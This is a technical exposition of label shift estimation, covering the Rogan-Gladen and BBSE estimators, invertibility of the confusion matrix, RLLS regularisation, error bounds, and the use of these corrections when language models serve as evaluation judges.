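Suppose the hospital has a much worse classifier, which catches 40% of the sick and wrongly flags 20% of the healthy. It is wrong about 24% of source patients, whereas a program that called everybody healthy would be wrong about only 10%. The classifier flags 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 20% = 26% of target patients, so the formula gives (0.26 − 0.20)/(0.40 − 0.20) = 30%, which is the true share of sick patients in the target. The estimate is correct despite the classifier's mistakes because the hospital knows how often it makes them, and the formula corrects for those rates.

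The program that calls everybody healthy can't be used to estimate prevalence, because it flags 0% of patients whatever the prevalence is. Its confusion matrix has a row of zeros. A program that flags 12.5% of patients at random fails for the same reason. In both cases $s=a$, so the formula divides by zero.

The formula works even if the classifier is worse than random, although Rogan and Gladen argued, according to Edwards and colleagues, that a procedure only counts as a test if it flags the sick more often than the healthy. If we swapped the labels on the running example's classifier, it would flag 20% of the sick and 95% of the healthy, which comes to 72.5% of target patients. The estimated share of target patients who are sick would still be (0.725 − 0.95)/(0.20 − 0.95) = 30%.

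A poor classifier makes the estimated prevalence less precise, because the formula divides any chance variation in the flagged share by $s-a$, which is 0.75 for the good classifier and 0.20 for the poor one. In a sample of 1,000 target patients, that variation alone gives the estimate a standard error of 1.9 percentage points with the good classifier and 6.9 points with the poor one.

With more classes it gets harder to see whether the matrix is invertible. Lipton and colleagues write that it is in the typical case where the classifier predicts each class more often for members of that class than for members of any other. With two or three classes this condition is enough, but with four it isn't. Here is a counterexample, with the true class in the columns:

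| Prediction | True A | True B | True C | True D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| B | 20% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| D | 20% | 20% | 10% | 30% |

The largest entry in each row is on the diagonal, as the condition requires. But a population that is half A and half B produces predictions in the same proportions, 30:30:20:20, as one that is half C and half D, so no amount of data would distinguish them. A safer condition is that the classifier is right more than half the time within every class, which guarantees that the matrix is invertible. Otherwise, one should compute the matrix and check whether it is invertible.

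Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) state the general principle in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*. Under label shift, any quantity $z$ computed from the input has the same distribution within each class in the source and the target. The weights can therefore be estimated by finding those that make the reweighted source distribution of $z$ match its target distribution. The answer is unique if the within-class distributions of $z$ are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted combination of the others. BBSE uses the predicted class as $z$, but the principle allows other choices, which gives the hospital some options when the matrix fails.

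### When the matrix has no inverse

Non-invertible matrices are common when a class is rare. Most classifiers compute a probability for each class and predict the most probable one, which is called a hard prediction. If the classifier never gives a patient a higher probability of being sick than healthy, its hard prediction is "healthy" for everyone.

The probabilities may still be informative. Suppose a classifier gives sick patients an average probability of sickness of 28%, gives healthy ones an average of 8%, and never goes above 50% for anyone. Among target patients the average is 0.3 × 28% + 0.7 × 8% = 14%, so the estimated share who are sick is (0.14 − 0.08)/(0.28 − 0.08), which is 30% again. The soft version of BBSE uses average probabilities in place of counts like this. The probabilities need not be accurate. If the classifier halved them all, the averages would be 14%, 4% and 7%,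 and the estimate would still be 30%. The hospital could also keep hard predictions and lower the threshold, for example to 15%, as long as the new threshold flags the sick and the healthy at different rates.

Lipton and colleagues also suggest merging classes that the classifier can't separate. For example, sick patients might have either bacterial or viral pneumonia, while the classifier only outputs "pneumonia" or "healthy". Its outputs don't show how many patients have each kind, but the hospital can treat the two as one class and estimate their total. This is safe if the classifier flags both kinds at the same rate. Otherwise a change in the mix alters the overall detection rate, as it did with younger and older patients, so merging can break label shift even when it holds for the separate classes. If detection fell from 80% to 74% and the hospital still assumed 80%, it would estimate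 a prevalence of 27.6% instead of 30%.

Their remaining suggestion is the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. When many weight vectors fit the data equally well, it picks the one with the smallest sum of squares, which is a strange default here. For the program that calls everybody healthy, the only informative equation is $0.1\,w_{\text{sick}}+0.9\,w_{\text{healthy}}=1$, and the pseudo-inverse returns 0.12 for the sick and 1.10 for the healthy. The hospital would conclude, without evidence, that prevalence had dropped from 10% to 1.2%. If the data can't determine the weights, it makes more sense to keep them close to 1, the value that corresponds to no shift.

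### The algorithm

As published, the full procedure runs as follows.

1. Split the labelled source data at random into two halves.
2. Train the classifier on one half.
3. Estimate the confusion matrix on the other half. If its smallest singular value, which measures how close the matrix is to being non-invertible, is at or below a chosen threshold, set every weight to 1.
4. Otherwise compute the predicted shares in the target and solve for the weights.
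5. Replace any negative weight with 0, and train a new classifier on the first half with these weights.

The threshold must be below $1/k$, because even a perfect classifier's smallest singular value can't exceed that. This value equals the source share of the rarest class, which is 0.1 in the running example. The smallest singular value is 0.079 for the actual classifier, 0.024 for the poor one, and 0 for the program that calls everybody healthy.

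Splitting the data matters because a classifier is usually more accurate on the examples it was trained on than on new ones. Suppose it flags 95% of the sick and 1% of the healthy in its training set. With those rates, the hospital would estimate a prevalence of (0.275 − 0.01)/0.94 = 28.2%. The bias is small here because the flagged share is close to the true prevalence, but it can be large.

An experiment by Saerens and colleagues seems to show this. They trained a neural network on artificial data with two equally common classes, estimated the confusion matrix on the training set, and applied the method to new samples of 1,000 cases. The average estimate of the first class's share was 18.1% when the true share was 10%, and 80.9% when it was 90%. Their network was right about nine times in ten, and a classifier with that accuracy would put 18% and 82% of those cases in the first class without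 any correction, so the correction had changed almost nothing. The most likely explanation is that the network made very few mistakes on its training set, which left the method little to correct.

Splitting the labelled data leaves only half for each step. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that with very little data, BBSE does worse than methods that need no split. When data is plentiful, they allow using the same data for both steps as a heuristic, though they can't say how large the resulting bias is. Often no split is needed because the classifier was already trained on other data. For example, a hospital using a classifier trained on patients from elsewhere can use all its own labelled patients to estimate the confusion matrix.

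Negative weights can appear when a class becomes rare in the target. If the disease has almost vanished, the classifier will still falsely flag about 5% of patients, and in one sample the share might happen to be 4%. The estimated prevalence is then (0.04 − 0.05)/0.75 = −1.3%, and the weight for the sick is −0.13. In training, a negative weight would lower the total loss whenever the new classifier did worse on sick patients, and because most training losses have no upper limit, the total could keep falling indefinitely. Replacing the weight with 0 prevents this, but the target shares then no longer add up to exactly 1. An alternative is to find the non-negative weights that come closest to solving the equations while keeping the sum of the shares at 1.

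A negative weight may be due to chance or to a change in the classifier's error rates, and it's worth checking which before clipping it. Under label shift, the expected share of patients flagged is between 5% and 80%, whatever the prevalence. In a sample of 1,000, a share of 4% could be due to chance, but 2% would be more than four standard errors too low, and it would be sensible to conclude that the error rates have changed. Edwards and colleagues similarly note that a Rogan-Gladen estimate of prevalence below 0 or above 1 may mean that the validation data don't apply to the study population.

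### Testing for a shift

Even when there is no shift, BBSE will return weights slightly different from 1, and using them adds noise. Lipton and colleagues therefore recommend testing for a shift first and correcting only if one is likely.

The test compares the classifier's predictions on held-out source patients with its predictions on target patients, using any standard test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. The predicted class shares are $C\mathbf 1$ in the source, where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones, and $Cw$ in the target, so the difference is $C(w-\mathbf 1)$. If $C$ is invertible, this difference is zero only when every weight equals 1, which means that no class share has changed.

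The test controls false alarms even without the label shift assumption. If the two populations are identical, any fixed function of the input has the same distribution in both, so a test at the 5% level will raise a false alarm about 5% of the time, however bad the classifier is. We need the assumption only to link a change in the predictions to a change in the class shares.

The test can detect smaller shifts with a better classifier. With 1,000 source and 1,000 target patients and the running example's classifier, the hospital would have an 80% chance of noticing a rise in prevalence from 10% to 16%. With the poor classifier, prevalence would have to reach 37% for the same chance.

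Saerens and colleagues proposed a different test in 2002, which compares how probable the new data are under the old class shares and under the best-fitting ones. In their artificial example, at the 1% level, it detected every shift of ten percentage points or more in all ten runs and gave no false alarms in the ten runs without a shift. Unlike the test on predicted labels, it relies on the classifier's probabilities being roughly right.

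Neither test shows that the shift is a label shift. With two classes and only the share of patients flagged, some prevalence will fit almost any count. Richer outputs, such as flags at a second threshold, allow a check. Suppose that at a stricter threshold the classifier flags 50% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. If prevalence really is 30%, it should flag 15.7% of target patients at that threshold. Flagging only 12% of a large sample would be evidence against label shift. Lipton and colleagues propose a more general check, which reweights the source inputs by the estimated weights and tests whether they now resemble the target inputs.

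### The 2018 experiments

Lipton and colleagues tried the detection test on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They randomly divided the images into training, validation and test sets of 20,000 each, then removed some fraction of the 5s from the training and validation sets. For predictions, they used a small neural network trained for five passes through the data. When they removed nothing, the test gave false alarms at the intended rate. When they removed half of the 5s, which lowers that digit's share from roughly a tenth to a twentieth, the test detected the change more often than a leading test that compared the images directly, and did almost as well as an ideal test with access to the true labels. With a network trained for only one pass, the test detected shifts much less often, and the smallest singular value of the network's confusion matrix was also lower.

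The main competing method for estimating the weights was kernel mean matching, in a version that Zhang and colleagues developed for label shift in 2013. It also looks for weights that make the source resemble the target, but it compares the inputs themselves. A kernel, a formula for the similarity of two inputs, implicitly turns each input into a long list of features. The method then chooses class weights so that the weighted average of the source features matches the average of the target features as closely as possible. It needs no trained classifier, but the user has to pick the kernel in advance, and a general-purpose measure of similarity may not pick up the differences between classes.

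Kernel mean matching also requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every example, which takes time proportional to the cube of the sample size. Lipton and colleagues could not run it on more than about 8,000 examples, and they left it out of their experiments on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. On MNIST, they drew random target proportions for the ten digits, with shifts ranging from mild to severe. BBSE's errors shrank faster than those of kernel mean matching as the sample grew.

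These results are good evidence that BBSE scales and that a trained classifier is a useful summary of an image. They are weaker evidence about real deployments, because the researchers created every shift by resampling, which guaranteed that the label shift assumption held. Kernel mean matching also got only five runs per setting, while BBSE got twenty. It is no longer the main alternative to BBSE, since Garg and colleagues found in 2020 that maximum likelihood estimates can be more accurate than BBSE.

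### Language models as judges

In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied the same correction to large language models used as judges. Developers often use one model to grade another's answers because human graders are slow and expensive. The judge makes mistakes, so the share of answers it marks as correct is a biased estimate of the true share. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) correct this bias with the Rogan-Gladen estimator. The judge corresponds to the screening classifier, a correct answer to a sick patient, and a "calibration set" of answers graded by both humans and the judge to the source data.

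If a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, it will accept 60% of all answers when half are correct. Its acceptance rate matches the model's true accuracy only when that accuracy is 75%, because the two kinds of mistake then cancel out. The rate overestimates accuracy below that point and underestimates it above.

Lee and colleagues assume that the judge accepts correct answers at the same rate in the calibration set and the test set, and likewise incorrect answers. The share of correct answers may differ between the sets. The BBSE lemma derives these equal acceptance rates, but Lee and colleagues assume them directly, so they don't need the answers themselves to look the same in both sets. They justify the assumption by pointing out that developers use the same judge with the same instructions throughout. This doesn't guarantee equal rates, because the judge may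 be more lenient towards long or polished answers, and one set may contain more of those. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest estimating separate error rates for different kinds of answers, such as short and long ones.

The main alternative is prediction-powered inference, which takes the judge's average verdict on the test set and adds the average difference between human and judge verdicts in the calibration set. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples this estimate has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimator when both sets come from the same distribution. Under label shift it is biased. Suppose the judge above is used when 50% of the test answers and 75% of the calibration answers are correct. The average difference in the calibration set is then zero, so prediction-powered inference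 leaves the judge's average of 60% unchanged, while the Rogan-Gladen estimator gives the correct 50%. The choice therefore depends on whether the calibration answers are a random sample of the answers under test.

Lee and colleagues tested their method on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply. The method removed most of the bias for all six models, and its 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. None of the seven judges they examined on this data was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat averaging the same number of human votes. They split the data at random, so there was no label shift between the two sets, and their evidence that the method works under label shift comes from simulations.

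They extend the method to several grades by inverting the full confusion matrix, as BBSE does. In a simulation of 1,000 papers on a six-point scale, the judge avoided extreme scores and put 312 papers in "weak accept", although only 250 belonged there. The corrected count averaged 265, but its standard error was about five times that of the raw count. They suggest merging categories when a grade has few human labels.

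The two-class version can also fail when there are too few human labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) uses a judge to check whether the items that language models recommend exist in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the researchers had only three labelled examples of items that were not in it, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) has more labels. Its judge decides whether two comments from different peer reviews make the same point, and it was right on 61 of 70 matching pairs and 91 of 94 non-matching pairs. The researchers apply those rates to 65,704 pairs, which assumes that the rates are the same throughout, and set any negative result to zero. If matches are rare, the corrected figure depends heavily on the judge's three mistakes among the 94 non-matching pairs.

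If a judge flags nothing, the Rogan-Gladen estimate cannot rise above zero, even when defects are present. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that screened conversations between customers and automated agents. It flagged nothing in one batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Elsewhere the judge had caught about a fifth of defects. If it had the same independent chance of catching each of the 23, it would miss them all less than 1% of the time. Either its detection rate was lower in that batch or the two figures aren't comparable, and the paper does note that the one-fifth figure counts kinds of defect rather than single messages.

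The assumption that error rates stay constant is most likely to fail when developers use one calibration set to compare two models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that any difference in the judge's error rates on the two models biases the comparison, and that the bias grows as $s-a$ shrinks. Suppose $s-a$ is 0.3 and the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers is 5 percentage points higher for one model than in the calibration set. If half of that model's answers are wrong, its corrected accuracy will be about 8 points too high.

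Fiedler's worst real case involves biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, on which Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, graded Qwen's answers passably, with $s-a$ at 0.38, but graded Gemma's little better than chance, at 0.09. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates made the error much larger, putting Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind that excluded the actual difference. Using separate error rates for each model widened the interval enough to include the actual difference, but it then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

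A developer can guard against this by having humans grade some answers from each model and comparing the judge's error rates, but this cancels some of the labour saved by sharing a calibration set. The comparison can also miss the problem. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, Fiedler found no clear difference in how well the judge graded them, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind.

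## How far off can the estimated weights be, and does regularisation help?

With two classes, BBSE divides any error in the flagged share by the detection rate minus the false positive rate, a difference of 0.75 in the running example. If the flagged share is off by 1 percentage point, the estimated prevalence is off by 1.33 points. If the classifier instead flags 55% of the sick and 45% of the healthy, the divisor is 0.10, and the same error moves the estimate by 10 points.

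Errors of that size are common, because in a sample of 1,000 target patients, the share flagged by the second classifier typically varies by 1.6 percentage points by chance. The estimated prevalence therefore has a standard error of 16 points, and a 95% interval around the true 30% would run from about zero to 61%. With this classifier, the hospital would need about 70,000 target patients to match the precision that the better classifier gives with 1,000.

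Errors in the source counts also affect the estimated prevalence. With the good classifier, an error of 1 point in the detection rate moves the estimate by 0.4 points, and an error of 1 point in the false positive rate moves it by 0.93 points. With the poor classifier, these shifts are roughly 3 and 7 points.

With 1,000 source and 1,000 target patients and the good classifier, these errors together give the estimated prevalence a standard error of about 2.6 points. The estimated target error is off by 0.15 times as much, or 0.4 points, so it is still useful. The estimated weight for sick patients is less certain, at 3 with a standard error of 0.38.

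### BBSE's error bound

With many classes, the smallest singular value $\sigma_{\min}$ of the confusion matrix $C$ takes the place of the single divisor. It is the smallest factor by which $C$ stretches any vector. Solving $Cw=\mu$ reverses the stretching, so it can multiply an error in $\mu$ by up to $1/\sigma_{\min}$, which is about 13 for the good classifier and 71 for the poor one.

Lipton and colleagues prove that, if $n>80\log(n)/\sigma_{\min}^2$,

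$$\|\hat w-w\|^2\;\le\;\frac{c}{\sigma_{\min}^2}\left(\frac{\|w\|^2\log n}{n}+\frac{k\log m}{m}\right)$$

with probability at least $1-3kn^{-10}-2km^{-10}$. Here $n$ is the number of labelled source examples, $m$ the number of unlabelled target examples, $k$ the number of classes, and $c$ a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. The bars denote the length of a vector, the square root of its summed squares. (The theorem calls $\sigma_{\min}$ an eigenvalue, but the proof uses the singular value.)

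Ignoring the logarithms, quadrupling both sample sizes halves the bound on the error. The two terms are added, so no number of target patients can make up for a small source sample. The true weights matter because each class's weight multiplies any error in that class's column of the matrix. In the running example $\|w\|^2$ is 9.6, compared with 2 without shift. The factor $k$ appears because each class adds a predicted share to estimate. Halving $\sigma_{\min}$ quadruples the bound on the squared error.

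The proof treats the estimate as the true equation with two perturbations. Write $\hat C=C+E_1$ for the estimated matrix and $\hat\mu=\mu+E_2$ for the estimated shares. BBSE solves $\hat C\hat w=\mu+E_2$, while the true weights satisfy $\hat Cw=\mu+E_1w$. Subtracting gives

$$\hat C(\hat w-w)=E_2-E_1w,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \|\hat w-w\|\le\frac{\|E_2\|+\|E_1\|\,\|w\|}{\sigma_{\min}(\hat C)}$$

where $\|E_1\|$ is the largest factor by which $E_1$ stretches any vector. (Lipton and colleagues take a longer algebraic route to the same place.) It remains to bound three quantities:

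1. The matrix error $\|E_1\|$ is at most $\sqrt{20\log n/n}$, by a standard inequality for averages of random matrices.
2. The vector error $\|E_2\|$ is at most $\sqrt{10k\log m/m}$, which comes from bounding each of the $k$ shares separately.
3. The estimated matrix's smallest singular value is at least $\sigma_{\min}-\|E_1\|$. The condition on $n$ makes $\|E_1\|$ at most half of $\sigma_{\min}$, so the divisor is at least $\sigma_{\min}/2$.

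Without that condition, chance could make $\hat C$ nearly singular and the weights arbitrarily large.

The bound is far too loose to serve as a margin of error. In the running example, the condition requires about 154,000 source patients. With that many source and target patients, and the proof's constant of 80, the bound on the error is 3.4, which is more than the length of $w$. The usual large-sample approximation gives a typical error of about 0.03. Part of the gap comes from the bound's confidence level, which puts the probability of failure below one in $10^{50}$.

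Li and colleagues object that such a bound can't be evaluated from data because its constant is unspecified. Their own analysis has the same two perturbations, but with explicit constants. If $\sigma_{\min}$ shrinks no faster than $1/k$, their bound on the range of plausible weights grows with $k^{3.5}/\sqrt n$ for the source data and $k^{1.5}/\sqrt m$ for the target data. The bound also requires a source sample large enough to keep the matrix from being nearly singular.

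### Choosing the predictor and the source data

The bound is more useful for deciding what to change. Lipton and colleagues suggest comparing the smallest singular value of each candidate predictor's confusion matrix and choosing the predictor for which it is largest. The hospital can compute these values from source patients alone. It may well estimate the weights with one classifier and use them to evaluate another.

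The most accurate classifier isn't always the best one for estimating the weights, as the comparison below shows. The standard errors are for 1,000 source and 1,000 target patients, with a target prevalence of 30%.

| Flags among sick / healthy | Share sick in source | Source error rate | $\sigma_{\min}$ | Standard error of prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 5% | 10% | 6.5% | 0.079 | 2.6 points |
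| 90% / 12% | 10% | 11.8% | 0.088 | 2.5 points |
| 40% / 20% | 10% | 24% | 0.024 | 11 points |
| 55% / 45% | 10% | 45% | 0.014 | about 25 points |
| 80% / 5% | 50% | 12.5% | 0.37 | 2.2 points |

The classifier in the second row makes nearly twice as many mistakes as the one in the first, but it estimates prevalence slightly better. (The figure of 25 points is rough, because with so few sick patients the divisor of 0.10 is itself uncertain by about half its size.)

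The first and last rows have the same classifier, but $\sigma_{\min}$ is much larger in the last because it cannot exceed the source share of the rarest class, which is 0.1 in the first row and 0.5 in the last. This limit holds because multiplying $C$ by a vector with a 1 for one class and 0 elsewhere gives that class's column, whose length is at most the class's share. Values of $\sigma_{\min}$ are therefore only comparable between predictors tested on the same source population.

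A class that is rare in the source makes the estimates less accurate because its detection rate is estimated from so few examples. If only 1% of source patients were sick, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 10 of them. The standard error would be 13 percentage points for the detection rate and more than 5 for the estimated prevalence. The weight for sick patients would be 30 instead of 3, so errors would also do more harm in training. According to *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (2022), BBSE performs worse when classes that are rare in the source become more frequent in the target.

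Lipton and colleagues therefore advise that, if you can choose which cases to label and know nothing about the target shares, the source set should have equal numbers from every class. In the running example an equal split is close to ideal, since the best source set for estimating a prevalence of 30% would be 44% sick. But the error falls only from 2.6 points to 2.2, because most of what remains comes from counting flags among the target patients.

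Much of the bound's growth with the number of classes also comes from measuring error in the weights rather than in the target shares. With 100 equally common source classes, an error of 0.1 percentage points in a class's target share is an error of 0.1 in its weight. Lipton and colleagues give a separate bound for the target shares, which multiplies the error in the weights by the largest source share. If the classes are balanced and the classifier is right equally often in each, that share cancels the $1/k$ in $\sigma_{\min}$.

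### Pulling the weights towards 1

Azizzadenesheli and colleagues proposed regularized learning under label shifts (RLLS) for cases where the estimated weights are too noisy to trust. Regularisation means adding a penalty that discourages extreme estimates. RLLS estimates the shift $\theta=w-\mathbf 1$, which is zero when no class share has changed. Subtracting the source's predicted shares from both sides of BBSE's equation gives

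$$C\theta=\mu-C\mathbf 1=b$$

The vector $b$ is the change in the predicted shares. In the running example it is (0.15, −0.15), and $\theta$ is (2, −0.22). RLLS then computes

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\;\|\hat C\theta-\hat b\|+\Delta\,\|\theta\|,\qquad \hat w=\mathbf 1+\lambda\hat\theta$$

The first term measures how badly a proposed shift fits the counts, and the second penalises large shifts. In the theory, $\Delta$ is a high-probability upper bound on the matrix error $\|E_1\|$. The factor $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, then scales the whole correction, so $\lambda=0$ makes every weight 1.

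Azizzadenesheli and colleagues left both lengths in the first formula unsquared because a squared penalty might shrink large shifts too much. Li and colleagues describe RLLS with both terms squared, which would make it ridge regression, a different estimator.

The choice has a striking consequence. If $\Delta$ is no larger than the smallest singular value of $\hat C$, the penalty has no effect at all, and $\hat\theta$ is exactly BBSE's estimate. To see this, call BBSE's solution $\theta_0$, so that $\hat b=\hat C\theta_0$. For any other $\theta$,

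$$\|\hat C(\theta-\theta_0)\|+\Delta\|\theta\|\;\ge\;\Delta\|\theta-\theta_0\|+\Delta\|\theta\|\;\ge\;\Delta\|\theta_0\|$$

and the right-hand side is the value at $\theta_0$. The first inequality uses the condition on $\Delta$, and the second says that a detour is never shorter than the direct path.

When $\Delta$ is larger than that, the effect can be abrupt. With 1,000 source patients and 95% confidence, the theoretical $\Delta$ in the running example is 0.097, just above the threshold of 0.079. Even if the counts were exactly right, RLLS would then return weights of 1.21 and 0.84 instead of 3 and 0.78, and the implied target shares would add up to 88%.

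Azizzadenesheli and colleagues used a hundredth of the theoretical $\Delta$ in their experiments because it worked better on simulated shifts, and they recommend choosing the value by cross-validation. They acknowledge that this smaller penalty weakens their guarantee by a factor of about a hundred. In the running example it would make RLLS identical to BBSE, so the penalty can only help when the estimated matrix is close to singular. For numerical labels, the guarantees in *Learning under Target Shift* also require that the regularisation not be too weak for the sample sizes.

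### When to switch the correction off

Azizzadenesheli and colleagues prove what was, to their knowledge, the first bound on the target risk of a classifier trained with estimated label-shift weights. Let $\hat f$ be that classifier and $f^*$ the best one of the same type for the target. With high probability,

$$R_q(\hat f)-R_q(f^*)\;\le\;\varepsilon_{\text{learn}}+(1-\lambda)\,\|\theta\|+\lambda\,\varepsilon_\theta$$

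The term $\varepsilon_{\text{learn}}$ is the cost of learning from a finite sample, which would remain even with the true weights. It grows with the flexibility of the classifier and with the size of the weights. The error in the estimated shift is, up to a constant,

$$\varepsilon_\theta\;\approx\;\frac{1}{\sigma_{\min}}\left(\|\theta\|\sqrt{\frac{\log(k/\delta)}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{m}}\right)$$

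where $\delta$ sets the confidence level and $n$ now counts only the source examples set aside for estimating the weights.

The last two terms of the risk bound describe a trade between bias and variance. Ignoring the shift costs $\|\theta\|$ however much data there is. Correcting for it costs $\varepsilon_\theta$, which shrinks as the samples grow. The bound is linear in $\lambda$, so its minimum is always at 0 or 1, and the resulting rule is a switch. The user names the largest shift to guard against, $\theta_{\max}$, and sets $\lambda=1$ if

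$$m\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\theta_{\max}^2\,(\sigma_{\min}-1/\sqrt n)^2}$$

and $\lambda=0$ otherwise. The rule leaves out constants and logarithms. With 1,000 source patients in the running example, a hospital guarding against a shift of length 2, about the true one, would start correcting at 112 target patients. If it expected prevalence to rise only to 15%, it would wait for about 1,800.

The rule is somewhat too cautious. Under it, a hospital with 1,000 patients in each sample would correct only if it wanted to guard against a prevalence of about 17% or more. But by the large-sample approximation, the estimated weights are closer to the truth than weights of 1 once prevalence passes about 12%.

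A switch is also cruder than necessary. If $\hat\theta$ is right on average and its mean squared error is $v$, the mean squared error of the weights is $(1-\lambda)^2\|\theta\|^2+\lambda^2v$. The best value is $\lambda=\|\theta\|^2/(\|\theta\|^2+v)$, which is always strictly between 0 and 1. In the running example it is about 0.96 with 1,000 patients in each sample, and about 0.7 with 100. The linear bound does not show this intermediate optimum because it adds worst-case errors.

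Numerically, the risk bound is no more usable than BBSE's. For $\lambda=0$, it allows an excess error rate of 201%, because $\|\theta\|$ is 2.01. Multiplying the error in each weight by the class's source share, as in the earlier formula for the bias, would have given a bound of 40%.

### Two claims about RLLS

Azizzadenesheli and colleagues claim two theoretical advantages for RLLS over BBSE. The first is that their bound on the error in the weights needs no minimum sample size. The bound does hold for any $n$, but it is uninformative for small samples. Setting $\hat\theta=0$ gives an error of exactly $\|\theta\|$, and the RLLS bound is smaller only when $2\Delta < \sigma_{\min}$. In the running example, that takes about 5,800 source patients at 95% confidence, even with unlimited target data. The required sample size still grows with $1/\sigma_{\min}^2$, as in BBSE's theorem.

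The same requirement applies to the switching rule, which makes sense only if $\sigma_{\min}$ exceeds $1/\sqrt n$. Here that means more than 161 source patients. Below that number, no target sample is large enough to justify correcting, but the printed formula still gives an ordinary-looking answer because it squares a negative difference. With 100 source patients, for example, it gives about 560 target patients as the point at which to start correcting.

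Azizzadenesheli and colleagues also claim to improve on BBSE's bound by a factor of $k$. This is true only of the squared error, and only of the part that comes from the target sample. With ten classes, that part of the unsquared error falls by a factor of about 3. The improvement comes from how they bound the error in the predicted shares, not from the penalty. Lipton and colleagues bounded each share separately and added up $k$ worst cases, while Azizzadenesheli and colleagues bounded the whole vector at once. The average squared errors of the shares add up to less than $1/m$, however many classes there are. Using this sharper estimate of $\|E_2\|$ in the proof for BBSE gives the same improvement.

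They also extend the risk bound to populations where label shift holds only approximately. They measure the violation by $d_e$, the average of $|1-p(x\mid y)/q(x\mid y)|$ over the target, and the theorem adds $2(1+\lambda)\,d_e$ to the bound. But their proof's bound on the error in $\hat\theta$ includes $2d_e/\sigma_{\min}$, and the theorem omits the division by $\sigma_{\min}$. Restoring it makes the extra term $2(1+\lambda/\sigma_{\min})\,d_e$. In the running example, full correction is then about seven times as sensitive to a violation as the printed theorem implies.

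### The 2019 experiments

Azizzadenesheli and colleagues tested RLLS on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They split each dataset into equal source and target pools, then drew samples with unequal class shares from one pool and balanced samples from the other. They repeated this 20 times per setting. They used a small neural network as the black-box predictor, then trained a second network on the weighted source data, with a larger image model for CIFAR-10.

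The clearest gains came with large samples and large shifts, where the reported weight errors were up to ten times smaller than those of the baseline methods and the reported accuracy was up to 20% higher. In one set of CIFAR-10 runs, each sample had 10,000 examples and a single class made up more than half of the source. Classifiers trained with RLLS weights were more accurate than those trained with BBSE weights at every size of shift, and their lead over unweighted training grew with the shift.

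When the target data was skewed instead, the methods had nearly the same accuracy, because always guessing the dominant class scores well. RLLS did better on a score averaged across classes, which counts rare classes as much as common ones.

Another experiment varied $\lambda$. The source had 1,000 MNIST images, with five of the ten digits cut to 1% each, and the target was balanced.

| Unlabelled target images | Most accurate classifier |
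|---|---|
| Very few | Unweighted ($\lambda=0$) |
| 10 to 500 | Partly weighted ($\lambda$ between 0 and 1) |
| More than 1,000 | Fully weighted ($\lambda=1$) |

In the low-sample runs, partial weighting raised accuracy by at least 10% over both no weighting and full weighting. With a worse black-box predictor, full weighting needed more target images to catch up, as expected from the dependence on $\sigma_{\min}$.

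The switching rule would have failed here. The rare digits had a 1% share, so $\sigma_{\min}$ was at most 0.01, and the rule makes sense only with more than 10,000 source images. Read correctly, it would never have switched the correction on, whereas the formula as printed would have done so at about 5 target images. The experiment therefore supports partial correction but not this way of choosing it. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues themselves wanted a rule that depends on the data rather than only on the sample sizes.

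Weighting didn't always help. On MNIST, with a predictor trained on skewed data and several digits cut to 1%, the weighted classifiers began to do worse than the unweighted one as the number of rare digits grew. On CIFAR-10, when the source class shares were drawn at random, even the true weights gave about the same accuracy as no weights, so better estimates of the weights would not have helped. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues conclude that their results don't settle how weighting would affect predictions on real-world data, where label shift usually doesn't hold exactly.

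It is also hard to tell how much of the advantage over BBSE came from the penalty. The penalty has no effect at a hundredth of its theoretical size unless the matrix is nearly singular, which is plausible for the most skewed sources but not for the milder ones. Li and colleagues mention that some implementations also force the weights to be non-negative, which could account for part of the difference.

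*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) included RLLS in a later comparison, using penalties copied from its published code, and favoured the approach named in the title. Garg and colleagues attribute BBSE's imprecision to information lost through coarse calibration, which no penalty on the weights can restore. Li and colleagues describe two newer methods for reducing noise in the weights. ELSA, from 2023, chooses what to match between source and target so that the weights have the lowest variance achievable in large samples. A 2025 method uses an entropy-based penalty to stabilise the weights across several sites that hold data.

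### What no method can beat

An upper bound shows how well one method does. A minimax bound gives the best worst-case performance that any method could achieve over a whole class of problems. Maity, Sun and Banerjee (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Approaches to the Label Shift Problem*, derive one for two classes. They study the excess risk, meaning how much worse a learned classifier does on the target than the best possible classifier. Up to constants, the smallest achievable excess risk with $n$ labelled source and $m$ unlabelled target examples is

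$$\max\!\left(n^{-\frac{2\alpha}{2\alpha+d}},\;\frac1m\right)^{\frac{1+\beta}{2}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of input dimensions, $\alpha$ (at most 1) describes how smoothly each class's distribution varies, and $\beta$ is larger when fewer cases lie near the boundary between the classes.

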